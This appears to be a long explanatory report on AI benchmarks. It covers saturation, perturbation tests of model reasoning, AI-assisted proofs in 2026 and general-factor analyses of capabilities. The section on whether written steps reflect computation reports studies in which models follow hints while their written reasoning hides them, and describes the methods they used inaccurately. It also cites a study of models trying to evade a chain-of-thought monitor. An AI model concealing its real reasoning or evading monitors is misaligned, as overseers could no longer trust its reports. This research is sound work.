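None of these tests came with a score that would count as AGI, but two related tests come closer. The papers introducing MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and MMMU, which adds pictures, both give tracking progress towards "Expert AGI" as an aim. The term comes from a 2023 framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, where it means a system at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The framework doesn't specify which adults or how many tasks, so no score on either test could show that a model had reached that level.

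### Studies of the turnover

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, gathered the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as passed once a model from any of the three companies reached 80 percent. Models had passed 27. Of the other 25, 15 were released in 2025 and eight in 2024, and the two older ones both involve understanding video. Once a company's models did well on a benchmark, the company tended to use it less often or not at all for later models.

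Deveci and Ataman also noticed that scores often drop when a harder test arrives. They suspect that apparent reasoning ability may depend on a test's design and on what models have seen before. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because a model four units above one test and level with the next will fall from 98 to 50 percent with no change in ability. A drop on new questions of the same difficulty would be much better evidence, and researchers look for one when they alter the problems in GSM8K. Deveci and Ataman also found that scores on tests of the same kind of reasoning generally rise together, which would be odd if each gain were specific to one test.

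A threshold of 80 percent is also a poor guide to whether a test can still separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divided the difference between the highest and fifth-highest scores on a benchmark by the expected random error to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the leading models differ by less than that error.

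OpenAI's launch table gives scores for six models on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that most companies use. The highest score is 96.0 percent and the fifth-highest is 93.7 percent. The researchers' method gives an expected error of about 8 points, so R is 0.28 and the index is 0.93, which counts as very high saturation. The index for FrontierMath Tier 4 is only 0.18, because the top five scores in the same table range from 98 to 73 percent. Tier 4 scores could therefore still distinguish Astra from its rivals, although OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test.

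Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. That count depends heavily on how they estimated the error. To stop huge tests from dominating, they treated each test as if it had the square root of its real number of questions, so GPQA Diamond's 198 questions count as 14. Using all 198 lowers its index from 0.93 to 0.34. When they tested the effect of this choice across the benchmarks, the ranking hardly changed, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the finding that nearly half were saturated.

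Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in the analysis. Older tests were more saturated, though the trend was modest, and larger tests were less saturated. The link with size is partly built into the index, since more questions mean less random error. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 tests were private, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of a similar age.

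Companies also decide which tests the public hears about. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements. The developers had created or helped create 36 of the tests they used on their own models. Developers also described the same test in different ways. Only 54 percent of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a programming test, presented it as one, and others called it a test of reasoning.

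Known errors did little to stop developers from citing Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60 percent of its mentions came after FutureHouse reported the errors.

Baack and colleagues argue that many of these tests are used to tell a story of progress towards AGI. The evidence is stronger for the tests' creators than for the companies that use them. The creators of MMLU-Pro and MMMU refer to AGI explicitly, but the companies mostly just list the scores, perhaps because their rivals do. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests that companies leave out. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without MMLU scores, which could reflect saturation, cost or marketing.

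### Which part of the recipe to give up

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes the recipe behind most of these tests. The tasks use only text, the answers are easy to grade, an expert can finish within several hours, and experts do better than AI. Epoch AI considers this recipe obsolete and says that new tests will have to drop at least one of the four elements. It expects that dropping any one of them can produce useful tests, and it doesn't rank the options.

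Benchmarks can move beyond text with little effort. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models scored around 40 percent, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. Tests can also be made longer. For example, having a model play many games of Magic: The Gathering would show whether it improves with practice, as people do.

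Using tasks that are hard to grade means paying people to judge the work, but some judges already do this for human entrants. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same rules as the students' solutions. Epoch AI suggests having AI work judged in the same way by short-story competitions, law reviews and awards for the best research paper. Results would come more slowly, but a prize that people already compete for has meaning outside AI research.

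The fourth option is to set tasks that experts can't do, as FrontierMath Erdős does. This is the best way to find out how far AI has gone beyond people. But because people can't do the tasks either, Astra's 3 percent is no evidence that it lacks human-level intelligence. ARC-AGI-4 may have the same drawback.

### Recalibration or protection

Most of the replacements in the two lines only changed the difficulty of the test. Researchers made MATH and FrontierMath to measure mathematical ability at different levels, and a model that passed MATH has still passed it even if it fails FrontierMath. GSM8K is especially good evidence for this reading because it was easier than MATH and came out later, while models were still failing MATH. People trying to protect the claim that machines can't reason would hardly have released an easier test.

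Replacing a benchmark protects a claim from refutation when someone treats a low score on it as proof of inability but then gives a high score no weight. FrontierMath's launch made this possible. If scores below 2 percent revealed a vast gap, a score of 98 percent should show that the gap has closed, at least for problems with a definite answer that a computer can check. Epoch AI hasn't tried to avoid that conclusion. When Astra came out, Burnham called it the "end of one era, start of another".

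People often don't say beforehand what a high score would mean. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than those that followed when models reached about 50 percent. He calls his earlier view naive. Burnham answers that a high score on GPQA could only show that a model can answer questions of that kind. He is right about what the test can establish, but people can say the same about any test after a machine passes it.

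Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. Designers could also write down what they expect a high scorer to be able to do outside the test, and later check that prediction. "Humanity's Last Exam" did part of this at launch, stating that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not be enough to suggest AGI. Replacing the exam once models score near the maximum would therefore be consistent with what it said at launch.

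## Do high scores show that a system reasons?

A pupil who gets every question right on an arithmetic test may have seen the answers beforehand, may have learned that "altogether" usually means "add", or may have worked the problems out. A language model's high score has the same possible explanations:

- Recall: the model repeats answers from its training data.
- Shallow pattern matching: the model has learned which operations usually go with which wording, and applies them without checking that they fit.
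- Reasoning: the model works the answer out.

All three give the right answer to a familiar question, so the score doesn't distinguish them. Researchers therefore alter the questions and measure how much the score falls.

### One problem, altered

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple added an irrelevant detail to a word problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The added detail was that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. This doesn't change the total, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

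One would expect that mistake from shallow pattern matching, because a number that follows "but" in a school problem usually has to be subtracted. A model that had memorised the original answer would have answered 190 and appeared to understand the problem. Changing Friday's number to 31 as well would catch both pattern matching and memorisation, since the right total would then be 31 + 58 + 62 = 151.

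| Version of the problem | Recall gives | Shallow pattern matching gives | Reasoning gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| 31 kiwis on Friday | 190 | 151 | 151 |
| Five small kiwis on Sunday | 190 | 185 | 190 |
| Both changes | 190 | 146 | 151 |

A real model may remember some answers and work out others. A system that reasons can also make mistakes, so one wrong answer is weak evidence that a model doesn't reason.

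### Fresh questions and irrelevant clauses

The simplest experiment is to write new questions of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write roughly 1,200 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from a language model. The new set, GSM1k, matched GSM8K in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems, so a model that had only learned arithmetic should have scored about the same on both.

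Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text, a sign that they had trained on it, tended to drop more, though the relationship was moderate. The scores of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hardly dropped. Even the models with clear drops solved many of the new problems, so contamination had raised their GSM8K scores but did not account for most of their correct answers.

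Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, and tested about two dozen models. Most scored somewhat lower on the new versions than on the originals, but GPT-4o fell only from 95.2 to 94.9 percent.

They also stressed that a model's score varied from one set of 100 questions to the next. Much of that variation is luck. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, chance alone will give its scores on sets of 100 a standard deviation of about two points (√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.022), and GPT-4o's scores varied by about that much.

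The irrelevant clauses lowered scores far more. GPT-4o fell from 95 to 63 percent, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 95 to 77 percent. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini lost about 66 points. Luck can't explain drops that large, and neither can recall, because the correct answers hadn't changed. Many 2024 models were evidently calculating with whatever numbers appeared in the problem.

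Children also calculate with irrelevant numbers. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six worked out an age from the numbers. They had learned that every number in a school problem is there to be used, which is true of nearly all the problems they meet. Presumably most of them could count correctly, so a habit like this can exist alongside an ability to reason.

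### What later repeats found

Later experiments tested reasoning models on harder problems. In *MATH-Perturb*, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote two variants of each of 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The original method of solution still worked on the first variant, but a small edit made it fail on the second. Models did well on the first kind, but o1-mini lost 16 points on the second and a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 13. Some of that loss may have occurred because problems that need a new method are harder. But the researchers also found models applying the old method where it no longer worked.

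Kai Yan and colleagues (2025) reported much larger drops in *Recitation over Reasoning*. When they changed a phrase in well-known elementary puzzles so that the familiar answer became wrong, the performance of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 fell by as much as 60 percent. They designed every question to mislead a model that recognised the original puzzle, so the test measures how badly models can be misled but gives little evidence of how often ordinary questions mislead them.

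These drops were measured on models from 2024 and early 2025, so they can't be taken as error rates for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. More recent results are more favorable. GPT-5.4 Pro did not score significantly higher on the FrontierMath problems that its developer could see than on those it could not. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, over the previous year and a half, models had come close to the average person's score on SimpleBench, a set of everyday trick questions. Scores still drop on questions designed to mislead, though it is unclear by how much, and there is little sign of a drop on questions that are merely new.

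### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers can also alter a question by making it longer. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size the researchers could set. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time. The player can place discs temporarily on a third peg but can never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

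To move n discs, a player has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs need 2^n − 1 moves. The method is the same for any number of discs, but three discs need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which need 31 moves, but by ten discs it almost always failed. Accuracy collapsed in the same way for the other models and puzzles, though at different sizes. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked problem-solving skills that generalise.

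*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen that listed Claude Opus as first author, appeared within days. Lawsen later said he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections are serious. The first is that the models had to list every move and reached their output limits before they could finish. At roughly ten tokens (pieces of words) per move, a fifteen-disc solution takes about 330,000 tokens, and Claude's limit in the experiment was 64,000, so no model could have passed.

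The objection doesn't explain the whole collapse, because by the same arithmetic ten discs take only about 10,000 tokens, and the answer would have fitted easily. Small errors that add up are a better explanation. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time completes 31 moves without a mistake 97 percent of the time, but 1,023 moves only 36 percent of the time (0.999^1023). For 32,767 moves, its chance is practically zero. A person writing out a thousand moves by hand would probably make a mistake too.

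Lawsen's other serious objection concerns the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues marked the models wrong for not finding one. That was plainly a mistake, but it doesn't explain all the models' failures, because they also failed with three pairs, a version that has an 11-move solution.

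Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen discs, and they wrote it correctly. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have recalled the program, which weakens the evidence that it reasoned.

Two follow-up experiments narrowed the disagreement. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, which removed the problem of output length. The models still had trouble at around eight discs. But they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Those puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because a solution for that many pairs requires a boat with at least four seats, which lets one pair stay aboard and ferry the others across.

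In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used a small, ordinary language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, they gave the model the current position and the rule for choosing a move, and it returned one move. They chose each move by a vote among the answers from several calls, so a single error did not spoil the solution. They also supplied the method and divided the task into steps, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have planned the task. It does show that a system can fail at a long puzzle even when it can do every step.

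The original experiment therefore showed that reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't carry out a simple procedure reliably for very long, but not that their reasoning was an illusion. The collapse is about what one would expect from a reasoner who makes occasional mistakes and doesn't catch them. The shrinking effort is harder to explain this way. Someone who understood that the puzzle had become longer would probably work longer on it, or say that the full answer wasn't worth writing out, and the models sometimes did say that.

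### Do the written steps reflect the computation?

Deveci and Ataman want benchmarks to score the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. That would help if the steps a model writes are faithful, meaning that they are the ones that lead it to the answer. Experiments in 2025 found that the written steps are often not faithful.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switched to A, the hint had very probably caused the change. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1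 39 percent. In the other cases, the models argued for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features approximated the sum, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model had computed the sum, but by a different method from the one it described.

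People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for a reason. A system that gives an unfaithful explanation may therefore still be able to reason, but its explanation shouldn't be used to prove that it did.

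A model's written steps are better evidence of how it reached its answer on hard problems, where it needs them, than on easy ones. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so its text may describe something else. In a long calculation, it has to write down partial results. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models on harder tasks of this kind in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They found that, without substantial help, models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing from a program that read their reasoning.

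AI-written mathematics raised a related problem in 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which came with a written argument and a proof in Lean. They showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written argument. A computer had checked every line of the Lean proof, but that check did not establish whether the written argument was sound. A valid formal proof is still valid regardless of what the system wrote while producing it, so readers can accept it without trusting the model's account of its own thinking.

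### Three proofs nobody could have recalled

A model can't recall a proof that nobody has written. AI systems proved three famous conjectures in the second half of 2026, and the amount of human involvement varied widely.

The cycle double cover conjecture concerns networks of points joined by lines. It says that every network without a bridge, meaning a line whose removal would cut off one part from another, has a set of loops that together cover every line exactly twice. In a pyramid with a triangular base, the outlines of the four faces form such a set, because each edge borders exactly two faces. The conjecture is hard to prove because many networks can't be drawn flat or wrapped neatly around a solid, so they have no obvious faces to use.

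OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved a long-standing math conjecture. People had chosen the problem, but the only special help was telling the model not to give up, according to *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026). Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician, told Howlett that the conjecture had received considerable attention over the years and that the proof was surprisingly short. A short proof is easier to find by chance than a long one, but specialists had been looking for this one for about half a century.

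The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ always changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.04 ÷ 2 = 0.02. x₂ has the same influence as x₁, so x₄ has the most. The conjecture says that if the value of f varies much, some bit always has a fair amount of influence, however many bits there are. The guaranteed influence shrinks only as a fixed power of the polynomial's degree, which is the largest number of bits multiplied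 together in one term.

The chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can therefore predict the answer on most inputs without reading many bits, by reading the most influential bit, then the next, until no remaining bit has much influence. So the proof rules out exponential quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random data.

Physical Superintelligence (PSI) is a startup whose research system ran a non-public Anthropic model. On the third day of a run, the system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the proof checker Lean accepted. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and it improved the result twice. PSI doesn't describe anyone suggesting ideas during the run, but Aaronson (2026) says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he doesn't know how much the company's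 harness contributed compared with the model.

The proof also drew on earlier human work. PSI credits ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, and four Stanford researchers had settled a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August. After reading the full proof, those four told PSI that it extends several lines of earlier work and brings everything together "in a rather magical way". Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years.

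### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the standard estimate.

In the first reported attempt, in August, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it did make progress on a related question, raising the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that AI had also shown, before the full proof came out, that no zero is more than 3/8 away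 from the line. Many readers on social media missed that his title was ironic.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof on 20 November. He had worked on it with Claude, and he steered the model much more than anyone is known to have steered the other two proofs. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he directed the work toward combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and that he found the right full-scale setting for them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He credits Claude with tens of surprising steps, including choosing the length of a chain of transformations that the argument depends on.

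Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and the letter is his own account. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also judged that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to Torres. The Riemann proof is the most impressive of the three as mathematics, but it is therefore the least clear evidence of what a model can do unaided. Still, guidance doesn't reduce the model's part to recall, just as a doctoral student whose supervisor suggests the approach still has to reason to complete the proof.

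The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. One expert told Quanta that Alpöge's short description of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version gave a reason to take it seriously. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written programs checked the proof. Two of those programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

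### Which explanations survive

The three results show that recalling the answer cannot explain everything these systems do. The only candidate source is a 940-page human draft on the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, which he had shared with some mathematicians months earlier. But Mowshowitz describes the draft as a distinct approach that was far from ready, and Torres notes that readers found problems in it within hours of its release.

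They are also very hard to explain as shallow pattern matching. Blind guessing wouldn't get far, even if the systems made huge numbers of guesses and let Lean throw out the bad ones. A proof of only 100 steps, with ten possibilities at each, has 10^100 combinations, and the Riemann proof is enormously longer. To finish the search, a system has to pick promising steps most of the time and keep track of how they fit together. Newell and Simon described this kind of selective search in the 1950s, and it counts as reasoning.

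The milder charge by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, that the system recombines known techniques, still stands. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Finding a new connection is recombination, and mathematicians have long considered it advanced reasoning. Williams adds that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet how much of it is new.

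The proofs also don't show that every high score comes from reasoning. A model that can prove a theorem will probably still recall the answer to a question it has seen many times.

### Mistakes on easy questions

A proof is also weak evidence of how often a model gets things wrong. If a system has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is over 99 percent (1 − 0.99^500), and a proof checker identifies the success automatically. Someone who asks an everyday question gets a single answer that no checker has tested. Companies also announce the theorems their models proved but seldom list the ones they didn't.

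Some of those attempts still contain mistakes that look absurd next to the proofs. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly got one GSM8K question wrong, though it noted that people do too. When asked how to get to a nearby car wash to have the car cleaned, some models suggested walking.

Epoch AI compares these slips to human cognitive biases, which mostly come from answering before thinking carefully. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many university students say the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Nobody concludes from this that the students can't reason, but an employer might want to know how often they make such mistakes before letting them do the accounts.

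Epoch AI thinks such slips are getting harder to find, and suspects that models would catch most of them during a longer task. This is plausible, but it is an impression that the usual benchmarks do little to test. Deveci and Ataman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adopted no new tests of common-sense reasoning between 2023 and the summer of 2025, but added many in mathematics and programming.

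## Does skill at reasoning come with other abilities?

Proving theorems is useful in itself, but people treat reasoning as a milestone because they expect other abilities to come with it. That expectation contains three claims:

- Scores on different tests rise together, so a model that reasons well is usually good at other things too.
- Training a model to reason makes it better at other things.
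- Models that reason well also do real work well.

The claim that models good at reasoning also tend to have other abilities needs different evidence from the claim that training reasoning improves those abilities. Among primary-school children, those with bigger feet tend to read better because both develop with age, but foot size doesn't improve reading. Similarly, two scores can rise together across models even if training one skill doesn't improve the other.

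### One number for many tests

To find out whether scores rise together, researchers borrow factor analysis and related methods from psychologists, who use them to find the general factor in human test scores. Suppose four invented models take two tests:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Office tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| B | 2024 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 90 | 85 |
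| D | 2026 | 90 | 80 | 85 |

The mean score on each test is 55, and the squared distances of the eight scores from 55 add up to 7,400. If we describe each model by its average alone, every score is off by 5, and the squared errors add up to 8 × 5² = 200. One number per model therefore accounts for 1 − 200 ÷ 7,400, or about 97 percent of the variance. In real analyses, researchers choose a weight for each test instead of taking a plain average, but the share of variance means the same thing.

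Almost all the variance comes from newer models being better at both mathematics and office tasks. In each year, however, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at office tasks. The figure of 97 percent therefore does not show that the two skills depend on a single ability, since newer models would also be better at both if their developers had worked on each skill separately.

Real scores show a strong general factor too. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, more than it usually does in people. However, many of the 591 were modified versions of far fewer base models, and all the tests used only text. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM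 Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. The index uses the same kind of S-shaped curve that psychologists fit to test questions, but treats each benchmark as a question with its own difficulty. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 within a category, such as between two mathematics tests, and 0.68 across categories.

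However, when Epoch AI analysed the scores behind the index in 2025, the main factor accounted for only about half the variance, compared with 90 percent in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The choice of tests probably explains much of the gap. The five tests behind the 90 percent figure all consist of written questions on mathematics, programming or academic knowledge, while Epoch AI's set also included playing video games, designing objects and operating a computer. A single number seems to describe models less well when the tests cover more than written problems.

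Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found a second, weaker dimension after accounting for the main factor. Models high on it were good at tasks that involve using a computer, but relatively bad at understanding images and at advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the bottom five were all from OpenAI. The dimension was only borderline significant, but it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on.

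*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also argued that the general ability masks specialised ones, because once it had removed the general factor, most correlations between tests turned negative and the average was −0.24. But removing that factor produces most of this negative correlation whatever the models are like. With each model's overall level gone, a model that does better than its own average on one test has to do worse on others, and with five equally weighted tests the average correlation comes out at about −1/4. The positive correlations that remained, between the hard tests MATH and GPQA and between school arithmetic and short programming tasks, are more informative.

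### Why scores might rise together

Epoch AI describes two possibilities. One is that a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at everything. The other is that the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, because customers want one model for many jobs and developers therefore try to improve everything at once.

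Researchers can remove part of the confusion by accounting for release dates. When *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* subtracted each benchmark's upward trend over time, the main factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. That is still high, so newer models being better at everything explains only part of it. But two models released in the same month can differ enormously in size, and larger models tend to do better on most tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of scores seemed to be a stand-in for model size, and built a statistical model that accounted for size separately, which made that factor unnecessary.

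Increasing a model's size could still improve a single general ability that raises its scores across different tests. The correlations don't rule this out, but they do show that much of what can be predicted about a model's other scores from its reasoning score can also be predicted from its size and age.

A small study by Haznitrama and colleagues is some evidence against the idea that reasoning in particular is central to a model's other abilities. They gave ten models from 2025 a picture version of Raven's matrices, the classic test of fluid intelligence in people and one of the best predictors of a person's other abilities. The models' scores correlated closely with their results on ARC-AGI-2 (0.87) but hardly at all with their average on standard benchmarks (0.09). With so few models, the true value of the second correlation could be a good deal higher.

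### Training on mathematics alone

Experiments that train the same model in different ways avoid comparing models of different sizes and ages. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a mid-sized open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics problems alone, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and the training rewarded those that reached the right answer. The table gives the average percentage score on the four tests in each group.

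| Tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense, following instructions and spotting false statements | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The two trained models are nearly equal in mathematics but differ widely in other abilities. Supervised fine-tuning cut the score for following instructions from 69.2 to 42.3 percent, while the score after reinforcement learning was 70.0. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and choice of words less than supervised fine-tuning did, and they suggest that this is why it does less damage. They saw the same contrast in more than 20 existing reasoning models. So one can infer little about a model's other abilities from its mathematics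 score without knowing how it learned the mathematics.

Some of the gains may not come from better reasoning. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, often fails to give its answer in the format a test expects. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), for example, the base model scored 13 percent on a standard set of mathematics problems, largely because it did not follow the answer template. Almost any further training would fix that. Before training, Huan and colleagues' model scored about 10 percent on both planning and conversation, so part of its later improvement could also come from learning the expected format.

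Two experiments from 2026 make this easier to judge because both started from the same smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained it with reinforcement learning on one of four subjects at a time, using 5,000 problems for each. Its mathematics scores rose by 18 to 26 points whichever subject it trained on. The researchers suspect that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in its original training, and that almost any kind of practice helped it use what it had learned.

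In logic, by contrast, training on one kind of puzzle helped little with others. Training on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth raised the score on those puzzles from 21 to 98 percent, but the score on a mixed set of other logic puzzles rose only from 3 to 6 percent. Most people would call both subjects reasoning, and someone who had mastered one would expect a better start at the other. Training on mathematics added 9 percentage points on the liar puzzles and 4 on the mixed set.

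Yang and colleagues also report that training on mathematics raised the score on GPQA's science questions from 10.7 to 19.6 percent. Both scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured the same base model at 43.4 percent on GPQA, and its score did not change after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

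Programming benefited much more. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics raised the score on short programming tasks from 58.5 to 82.9 percent, although the training set contained almost no programming. They also checked a sample of mathematics answers and found that the gains in mathematics came mostly from fewer reasoning mistakes, not tidier formatting.

Their next experiment makes reasoning look less special. They trained another copy of the model on ordinary conversation, using a second model to score its replies, with no right answers to check against. That copy scored 82.3 percent on programming and 79.2 percent on mathematics, where the copy trained on mathematics scored 79.8. In open-ended conversation, judged by how often a copy's replies beat a reference model's, the conversation-trained copy won 61.2 percent of the time and the mathematics-trained copy 29.9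 percent. Training on conversation therefore improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved conversation less than half as much as training on conversation did.

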